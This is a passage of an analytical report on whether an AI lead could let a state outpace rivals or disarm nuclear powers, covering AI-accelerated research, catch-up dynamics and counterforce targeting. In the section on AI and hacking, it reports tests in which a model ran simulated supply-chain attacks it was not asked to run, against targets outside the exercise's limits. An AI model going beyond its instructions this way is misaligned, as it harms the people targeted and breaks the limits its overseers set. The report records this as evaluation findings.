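A government seeking a technological lead might try to raise its population's intelligence. The most practical method available today is embryo selection, in which a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the embryos' DNA and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, although larger effects could build up over several generations.

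*Choose the best of your virtual children*, a 2016 blog post, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points over choosing one at random. The calculation assumes that the genetic differences among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. On average, the best of ten random draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. The best of 100 is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 18.8 points, only about seven more than the best of ten.

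In 2014 nobody could predict IQ from DNA accurately enough for this. Geneticists have since built polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, but later estimates of the gain are much lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based mainly on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the maximum gain at nine IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at six, because scores that seem to work across a population predict much less of the difference between siblings.

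| Estimate | What it assumes | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Best of ten, with accurate prediction | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Best of ten, with the best possible score | 9 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Best of ten, with the best score of 2016 | About 3 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Real patients, after losses during fertility treatment | 0.4 to 0.7 |
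| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | Best of ten, with the best possible score | 6 |

The gain grows with the square root of the share of IQ differences that a polygenic score explains. The six-point figure assumes 14 percent, but current scores explain 4.9 percent, so the same method would now give about 3.5 points. That is less than the eight-point average difference between one person's results on an IQ test taken twice, 30 days apart. Most patients also have about five embryos to choose from, not ten, and the best one may not survive storage or implantation. The first baby selected with polygenic scores was born in 2020, but the procedure's effects are small.

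Even small gains in IQ can matter at the top of the range, where many important scientists might be found. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 3.5 points, roughly one in 350 would. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that probably no more than about 10 percent of Americans would ever use embryo selection, because it requires fertility treatment. If 10 percent of births used it, the number of children above 145 would rise by only about 11 percent, and it would take 40 years of such births to fill the country's workforce.

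**Embryo selection is too slow to be a good way to outpace a rival.** A child selected in 2027 would probably not lead a research programme before the 2050s, whereas Pimpale thinks an AI leader could break out in two to five years. A rival would see an embryo programme decades before it mattered and could copy it with its own fertility clinics.

Iterated embryo selection could produce much larger gains. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine those to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom envisaged that turning stem cells into mature sperm and eggs would take six months or less. A laboratory could then pass through many generations without waiting for children to grow up, although the last generation would have to grow up before it could do any research. Nobody can yet use this technique with human cells. *Iterated embryo selection*,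 an encyclopedia entry, reports that the typical forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm in the 2030s. In the surveys it cites, 13 to 28 percent of the public approved of selecting embryos for intelligence, although attitudes to IVF improved sharply after the first IVF birth in 1978.

### What AI has done so far

AI could spread expertise much faster, because a company can give millions of people access to a new model on the same day. Some experiments have tested whether this already helps beginners do dangerous things, and the evidence differs between biology and computer hacking.

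A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested 153 beginners on laboratory biology, some with help from AI models and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent achieved the main outcome, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, which is four people and five people if the groups were about equal in size. AI gave no measurable advantage in completing the work, which suggests that practical laboratory skill is still hard to get from a chatbot.

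The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. With so few successes, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points to AI raising it by about six, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. A trained biologist, or a group with years to practise, might benefit in ways that beginners do not. The result is a reason to doubt that AI has already made biological attacks easy, but it is weak evidence about how much AI will help attackers in 2027.

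The results for hacking are more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models exceeded the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In September it published tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

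The researchers had not asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the limits of the exercise. The tests therefore measured whether the model would go beyond its instructions, as well as its skill. The model ran without OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. They are a better guide to what might happen if criminals stole the model or others built an equally capable one without filters. How soon that happens depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leading AI.

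The difference between the two fields makes sense because a hacker can test an attack thousands of times on a computer, while a biologist has to grow living cells, which takes time, and learn from failures that may be hard to interpret. Hacking is also easier to defend against with the same tools. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's owner, who can fix it and send the fix to every user. Hospitals and small businesses that install fixes late would be the most exposed, but a cyberattack that reached nuclear command and control would be much more serious.

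### Stronger central control

If dangerous knowledge will spread anyway, someone could try to watch everyone who might use it. Bostrom argues that protection against every kind of black ball would require very effective policing within countries and strong global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings as they arrive and flags anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

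Domestic policing would not be enough. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Surveillance also would not stop governments from striking first, and Bostrom notes that strong domestic control has historically helped states fight bloodier wars. His remedy for that danger is an international body that could ban a weapon and inspect every country that might build it.

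He acknowledges the drawbacks but leaves most of them outside his argument. A despotic government could use the cameras to suppress any opposition. A world government that adopted a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. He makes no overall judgment about whether the protection would be worth these drawbacks.

Bostrom argues for starting work on a surveillance system early because it would take many years to build, whereas a scientist could publish a dangerous result one week and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but it would then be ready for the first leader who wanted to abuse it. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup by whoever controls superintelligence also applies here, since the same few people might run the surveillance system.

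Nuclear weapons are a further difficulty. Bostrom says that one superpower could in theory become dominant enough to impose protection on the rest of the world in an emergency. But Russia, China or North Korea could refuse to put its citizens under foreign surveillance, and the superpower could not force a country that still had a second-strike capability. Trying to overcome that capability first could cause the preventive war that Rendall and his co-authors fear, and the harm from such a war is far more certain than the harm from a black ball, which may not exist. Voluntary agreement would avoid this danger, but governments have tried for decades to eliminate nuclear weapons and failed, even though everyone accepts that the weapons are dangerous.

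### Spreading defences

The alternative is to make defences spread faster than the means of attack. Bostrom calls the general idea differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps to have the vaccine before the disease. He suggests improving outbreak monitoring and the detection of secret weapons programmes.

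Companies have too little reason to do this work on their own. A firm that pays for a system to detect epidemics early cannot recover its full value, because everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing. Nielsen considers this the unsolved part of the idea, both in Bostrom's version and in "d/acc", a similar proposal by the programmer Vitalik Buterin. Nielsen discusses new ways to finance shared protection, as well as a tax on AI companies for the harm their models cause. He compares it to a carbon tax, and points out that open models can also bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them, which would make the right rate hard to set.

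Some dangers might have no adequate defence. Bostrom warns that destructive technology may keep its advantage over protective technology even after both are fully developed, in which case extra time would only postpone the disaster. Defences also tend to reach rich countries first. In a pandemic, people without vaccines would suffer most, and the virus could keep mutating among them until it threatened everyone again.

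Still, the evidence so far supports spreading defences more than it supports watching everyone. The biology trial found no large effect on beginners, and software owners can use AI to repair the flaws it finds. Defences can also help before every country agrees to them, and a disease-monitoring system that fails does less damage than a world government that fails. This approach can include some central control. Bostrom suggests licensing, background checks for people in certain laboratories, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. These measures would restrict a few thousand workplaces rather than billions of people, but they would be inadequate if someone discovered a recipe that needed only common materials.

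Governments would also have to choose defences that do not alarm other governments. A vaccine protects people in every country that receives it without weakening anyone's nuclear deterrent. A large missile defence might save New York from a single missile launched by a terrorist, but it could also threaten Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

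## How large a lead AI can give and how long it lasts

If rivals can match a leader's AI within months, the leader has little time to use it against a nuclear power. What the leader could do in those months depends on how fast AI is improving and how long it takes to turn better AI into working weapons.

### A lead in time and a lead in capability

A lead can be measured in time, as how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, or in capability, as how much better the leader's AI is today. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader's AI 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's. A six-month lead therefore makes it 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable if capability doubles every four months, compared with 64 times in the earlier example of monthly doubling.

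According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling roughly every four months. Nobody has reported a doubling time of one month.

The follower will probably speed up too. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from four months to one for a year, then returns to four because the easiest improvements have run out. The follower goes through the same changes six months later.

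| Months since the leader sped up | How many times as capable the leader's AI is |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 6 to 12 | 64 |
| 15 | 13 |
| 18 | 2.8 |

The follower is always six months behind, but for about a year the leader's AI is at least 13 times as capable as the follower's. The advantage then shrinks to what it was at the start, so the leader has its best chance to build its weapons during that year.

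The follower might instead speed up at the same time as the leader, perhaps by using a copy of the leader's AI for its own research. The leader's AI would then stay 2.8 times as capable as the follower's, and the follower could reach the leader's present level in about six weeks instead of six months. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if its rivals don't speed up too.

### When AI improves AI research

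In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion." *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which that would happen.

Better AI helps researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. More efficient training produces a better model from the same chips, and that model helps with the next round of research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Cunningham and his co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or chips.

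For that to happen, a 1 percent gain in training efficiency has to lead, through the better AI it produces, to more than another 1 percent. They break the loop into three steps:

1. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many different tests.
2. Each extra point increases research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
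3. Each 1 percent of extra research effort eventually adds about 1 percent to efficiency. This is a rough estimate, based on years in which both about tripled annually.

The loop sustains itself if each point on the index increases research effort by more than about 15 percent, because 0.065 × 15 is roughly 1.

They estimate the real figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At that rate, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 percent. Even that estimate is probably too high, because Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers very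 likely overestimated their productivity.

A loop below the threshold can still make research much faster. If each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, an initial 1 percent gain eventually adds up to 2.5 percent (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress. The 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and each point is probably worth more now than it was then, so Cunningham and his co-authors don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

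An acceleration could also run out. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step 100 times as efficient, the computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors expect such "growth spurts" and think progress will be fastest in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A leader might therefore become far better at hacking without becoming much better at building interceptors.

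### Is AI research already speeding up?

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, but Claude did not work fully on its own in any area the company measured.

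These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the company's AI improves. If Claude writes code faster than engineers can check it, much of the gain is lost while the code waits for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic for this reason. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress in September.

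METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for 11 weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration.

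The doubling depends partly on how METR did the analysis. Its main calculation, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

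Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 percent a point, productivity doubles every five points, so these answers would put Anthropic above the threshold if the two models were less than five points apart. But METR considered the answers very weak evidence. The employees gave them quickly in informal polls, and a person who works faster doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

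Anthropic's research has probably sped up, mostly because of AI, but there is no good evidence yet that the acceleration would continue without more people and chips. Even a doubling of one company's pace could matter if rivals didn't match it. If a company started six months ahead and improved twice as fast as its rival, then after a year the rival would need another 18 months to reach the point the company had already reached. But METR assessed only Anthropic, and other companies are automating too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

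### How rivals catch up

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A government could therefore get fairly advanced AI without spies or a large research programme of its own. But Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one had grown from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

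The most useful recent estimate of the American lead over China is Pimpale's, at about seven months. If capability doubles every four months, the best American AI is about 3.4 times as capable as China's best. A ranking in which people vote on models' answers shows a smaller gap. In March 2026 Stanford HAI listed Anthropic's best model at 1,503 points, Alibaba's at 1,449 and DeepSeek's at 1,424. A 54-point lead means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time. But people asking ordinary questions may not notice a difference that would matter a great deal in AI research.

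Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies have not released. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic had three unreleased models that it had finished training between July and October. A Chinese company that matched Anthropic's best public model in November could still have been several months behind.

**Theft of model weights.** A thief gets the leader's model as of the day of the theft, which can immediately erase a long lead in time. But the stolen copy soon becomes outdated. If the leader's capability doubles every month and the thief needs two months to get the model running, the leader's AI will by then be four times as capable as the stolen one. The thief would have to steal again or use the model to speed up its own research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that companies will soon be able to keep out a determined state, which is a strong objection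 to any plan that requires a long lead.

**Learning from a rival's outputs.** A follower can also send the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The follower can do this without breaking into anything, by posing as an ordinary customer. The leader can try to spot suspicious customers, but its surest protection is to keep its best model private.

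A company that keeps a model private gives up revenue from customers that would help pay for the next one. Cunningham and his co-authors describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model better. A company that sold nothing would need investors or a government to replace that money.

### What keeps rivals behind

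A rival that steals the leader's model still needs chips to run it and to test new ideas. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If each experiment takes the same amount of computing power for both, a rival with the leader's model and a tenth of its chips could test only a tenth as many ideas.

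The disadvantage can be greater still, because some training methods work much better on a large scale. In the usual simple model, capability is training efficiency (A) multiplied by computing power (T), so a rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the computing power is a tenth as capable. In an appendix, Cunningham and his co-authors consider an extreme alternative in which improvements in A help only as long as A is smaller than T:

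capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 for both sides, a leader with a T of 100 scores 100 × 100 = 10,000. A rival with a T of 10 scores 10 × 10 = 100, so it has a tenth of the leader's computing power but a hundredth of its capability. Too few chips could also hold back the leader, since a sudden advance in its methods would bring little benefit until it had enough chips to use them.

A country can fall behind in AI computing power even if its own stock doesn't shrink, because the world's stock has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If that growth continued while export controls kept a country's stock at its present level, after 14 months its share of the world total would be about a quarter of what it is now. No country is quite in that position, since China makes its own chips and can still buy some from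 Nvidia.

Secrecy also protects a lead. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had removed evidence from METR's assessment partly because it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Other companies could use Anthropic's methods to speed up too, which would make its lead less useful.

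But a leader that stops sharing may slow itself down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, progress across the field can be self-amplifying even if no single organisation's progress would be on its own. A secretive leader can still read what others publish, but if they respond by publishing less, it will have to make more of the improvements itself. Secrecy also leaves rival governments unsure how far behind they are, which can add to the fear that could lead them to attack preventively.

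### From a design to a fielded force

Building and testing a new weapon can take years even when a government gives it priority. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested its first bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945, after an enormous wartime effort. Building the large arsenals of the Cold War took far longer.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The paper estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and that the useful work done with each unit of it grows tenfold, so AI's research effort could grow by a factor of 25 a year. At that rate, a year after AI matched the research effort of all human researchers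 combined, it would be doing about 25 times as much.

This technology explosion would shorten some stages of a weapons programme much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or computer simulation, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as sea trials of a submarine detector would be.

They also expect an industrial explosion to follow, in which robots and automated factories would build more robots and factories, so production could expand without waiting for more workers. The table shows why this growth might matter more than faster invention. The number of months in each stage is invented for illustration.

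| Stage | Today | With a technology explosion | With an industrial explosion too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Building factories | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Production | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Training and deployment | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| **Total** | **96** | **69** | **28** |

Suppose the rival first notices the programme when the leader starts building factories, and needs two years to produce enough decoys and extra launchers to counter it. Today the rival would have 54 months of warning. With a technology explosion alone it would still have 54, because AI would shorten only the stages before the rival notices. With an industrial explosion as well, it would have 16 months, eight fewer than it needs.

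These delays affect the follower too. If both countries have the same industrial capacity and go through the same stages, a six-month lead in AI becomes a six-month lead in fielded weapons, whether the programme takes 96 months or 28. But if the follower starts with twice as many factories and each country's capacity doubles every year, the leader needs a one-year head start just to match the follower's output. This is a particular problem for the United States because China has the larger manufacturing sector.

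The cyberattacks Aschenbrenner envisions and the better satellite image analysis Winter-Levy describes would avoid most of this delay, because neither requires a new factory.

### Physical bottlenecks

The main objection to a rapid industrial explosion is that factories need materials, electricity and permission to build, which AI cannot supply through better reasoning alone. Local opposition, for example, helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and his co-authors take from *The Economist*. A country building mines, power stations and robot factories at the same time would probably meet more opposition, although a government that feared losing a war might overrule it.

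AI research also has physical limits. More automated researchers would mean more experiments competing for the same chips. Larger training runs also cost more, and the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them. They expect the overall gain from computing power and better methods to slow from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold a year over the next decade.

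METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck was not overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

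None of this evidence is about weapons production. Physical bottlenecks are a stronger objection to a plan that needs thousands of new interceptors than to one that relies on better software.

Governments may also be unable to decide as quickly as the technology changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. A leader whose weapons improved every month would have little time to learn what the weapons could do before deciding whether to rely on them.

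### Signs that a decisive lead is forming

A decisive lead would show up first in AI research and later in factories and armed forces. No single measurement would be enough to identify one, because a country could have much better AI but no new weapons, or many new weapons that its rival could easily counter.

| What to measure | What would suggest a decisive lead |
|---|---|
| Gap between the leader's and follower's best models, including unreleased ones | The follower needs years to catch up, not months |
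| Extra research effort for each point on the Epoch index | It stays above about 15 percent |
| Work that AI does without people | It covers most of AI research, including choosing what to study |
| Share of the world's AI chips | The leader's share keeps growing |
| Time from a tested prototype to large-scale production | It falls from years to months |
| New sensors, interceptors and other weapons in service | They increase faster than the rival can build countermeasures |

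Companies have much of the information about AI research but publish little of it. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to report how quickly their training methods are improving, how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence is too weak to forecast where automated research is heading, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or rule out.

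New factories and weapons would be easier for a rival government to see than AI research, but by the time it saw them, it might have little time to respond. Better information about AI research would warn it earlier. It could use the extra time to protect its nuclear forces, or to sabotage the leader's AI before the factories were ready.

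## Whether nuclear forces can be found and disabled

A group that used its AI lead to develop new sensors and weapons would have to use them against four kinds of target: missiles in silos, missiles on trucks, bombers and submarines. Each is protected differently, so a breakthrough against one may do nothing against the others. The best-known argument that all four are becoming easier to destroy comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Without assuming superintelligence, they argue that accurate weapons have made thick concrete less protective, that better sensors are making hiding less effective, and that arms cuts since the Cold War have left attackers with fewer targets.

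### Silos

A silo's concrete protects its missile from a near miss but not from a direct hit. One warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their own article. The chance rose because missile guidance improved and submarine crews could determine their positions more precisely.

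If each warhead's success is independent of the others', an attacker in 1985 would have needed about 49 of these warheads for a 99 percent chance of destroying one silo, while today it would need two. In practice it could not have used 49, because one warhead's explosion can destroy or deflect the next, a problem called fratricide. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why accuracy removes most of this problem. Some modern warheads will malfunction on the way, but those that arrive won't miss. The second warhead therefore matters only if the first fails, and then there has usually been no explosion to disturb it.

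Lieber and Press use 200 silos as an example of a large force that an attacker could plausibly eliminate. The table applies their 90 percent figure to those 200 silos.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Silos surviving on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

More accurate missiles can also carry smaller warheads. The pressure from an explosion depends roughly on its power divided by the cube of the distance, so a warhead that lands ten times closer needs only a thousandth of the power. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect navigation based on quantum sensors to become practical within 10 to 20 years. It could reduce a missile's typical error from about 100 metres to a few metres without satellites. They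 estimate that an attack on American silos with smaller, more accurate warheads might kill 10,000 to 40,000 people, compared with 1 to 7 million using current warheads. But an attacker would still need large warheads for bomber bases and deeply buried command posts, so a full disarming strike would kill several million.

The owner can dig more silos than it has missiles. If it hides 100 missiles among 300 silos, the attacker has to hit all 300. The owner can also plan to launch on warning, which carries the risks of false alarm described earlier. During the 1960s the Soviet Union cut its missile forces' response time from several hours to minutes.

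Governments have worried for decades that missile silos are vulnerable to attack. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Americans had earlier feared that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos. *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008) describes how a panel called "Team B", formed in 1976, influenced intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". The article considers the American vulnerability of that period imaginary.

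AI can add relatively little to an attack on missile silos. An attacker already knows where they are and can hit them, so whether the missiles survive depends mostly on whether their owner launches them in time.

### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher survives by moving away before the warhead arrives. At 40 kilometres an hour, it can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, so an attacker must either follow it continuously or predict where it will go.

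Satellite cameras cannot follow a target continuously because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land for about 30 percent of the year on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but radar satellites have been very expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied their use for tracking launchers. It estimated that observing an average location 75 percent of the time, at one-metre resolution, would take 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. A Finnish company, ICEYE, now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. However, Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each one can survey only about a hundredth as much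 ground as a large satellite in the 2007 study.

By that measure, matching the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones and cost $44 billion to $88 billion, not including launch. That is not much of a saving. But if AI reduced the cost of military hardware tenfold, as Pimpale expects, the small satellites would cost about $4 billion to $9 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. Cost has been one of the main obstacles to tracking launchers, and AI might remove it.

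A mobile missile launcher usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck and guards, and their crews communicate with one another and with headquarters. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the United States tried to use such communications to find Soviet mobile missiles. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme whose goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. American intelligence agencies intercepted radio signals and tried to learn where each unit usually went. The Pentagon also began developing a stealthy drone to watch the launchers from inside Soviet airspace, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

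Most of the results remain secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely" or "could have." Even the official goal fell well short of disarmament. If the Soviet Union had 100 launchers on the roads, an American strike that met the goal would have left 25 to 50 of them intact.

Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor guide to a nuclear war. The United States had not studied the Scud units' habits beforehand, and a Scud weighs less than half as much as a Soviet SS-25 missile, so it is easier to move and hide. A nuclear attacker would also not need to locate a launcher as precisely as a pilot with conventional bombs would.

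They also point out that the Iraqi crews kept their messages from being intercepted by using landlines and couriers. A nuclear state could do the same, but its leaders would then either have slow, unreliable contact with their launchers or have to let the crews decide when to fire.

According to Fetter and Sankaran, an algorithm that mistook 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. An attacker could reduce the number of false targets by ruling out vehicles unlikely to be launchers. An SS-25 launcher, for example, weighs more than 100 tons, so it can use only certain roads. If such clues ruled out 99 percent of the other vehicles, there would be about one false target for each real one, and the attacker could hit both.

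A nuclear-armed country can disguise its launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that would look like a common semi-truck and weigh about as much as a loaded one. In satellite photographs, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. A country could also deploy hundreds of cheap transmitters that send false radio signals for each real transmitter.

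Recognition software can fail even when no one is trying to deceive it. The US Air Force trained a program to recognise a missile viewed from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Much better AI would probably make fewer such mistakes, but an attacker would still have to find out how well it performed against wartime disguises it had not been trained on.

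AI could save an attacker years of preparation by searching old recordings and images for habits that analysts had missed. But the recordings would lose much of their value if the rival changed its routines.

A country's size also affects how easily its launchers can be found. Lieber and Press modelled how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could cover, and found its launchers very exposed. But, as Ludvik points out, they acknowledge in a footnote that the result does not carry over to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Even for North Korea, the huge volume of satellite data is just one of the challenges, according to a specialist quoted by Inside Science. AI would help with the data, but it would not stop North Korea from developing countermeasures.

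Because Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, Pimpale thinks satellite tracking would matter only if the rival was already on alert. The simplest countermeasure is to keep some launchers outside the garrisons at all times, although this costs money, wears out the vehicles and exposes them to accidents.

### Bombers

Bombers on the ground are the easiest nuclear forces to destroy. They are large, thin-skinned and parked at known airfields. They survive by taking off on warning or spreading out to other airfields in a crisis. Both need preparation, and in 1960 the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall called Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" because their crews needed six to eight hours just to load them.

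On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed that a much weaker country could reach such aircraft deep inside Russia. Ukraine's security service smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them from near the airfields. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of them. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged attacks in five regions but said it had repelled them in three.

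The attack succeeded without expensive missiles or a large technological lead, but it did not come close to disarming Russia. Ukraine had prepared for about a year and a half, and even by its own count about two-thirds of the cruise-missile bombers escaped. It did not target Russia's silos or submarines. The smuggling would be harder to repeat, since Russia now knows to look for it.

A technological leader might do this on a larger scale, with more capable drones that reached every base at once. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that cyberattacks on radars could help stealthy drones get past air defences, though they say the most advanced of these drones are still experimental. The bombers' owner can protect them by building covered shelters, guarding a wider area around each base, using more airfields and keeping some bombers ready to take off. Satellites can reveal some of these preparations,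 and an adversary that saw bombers about to disperse might feel pressure to attack before they left.

### Submarines

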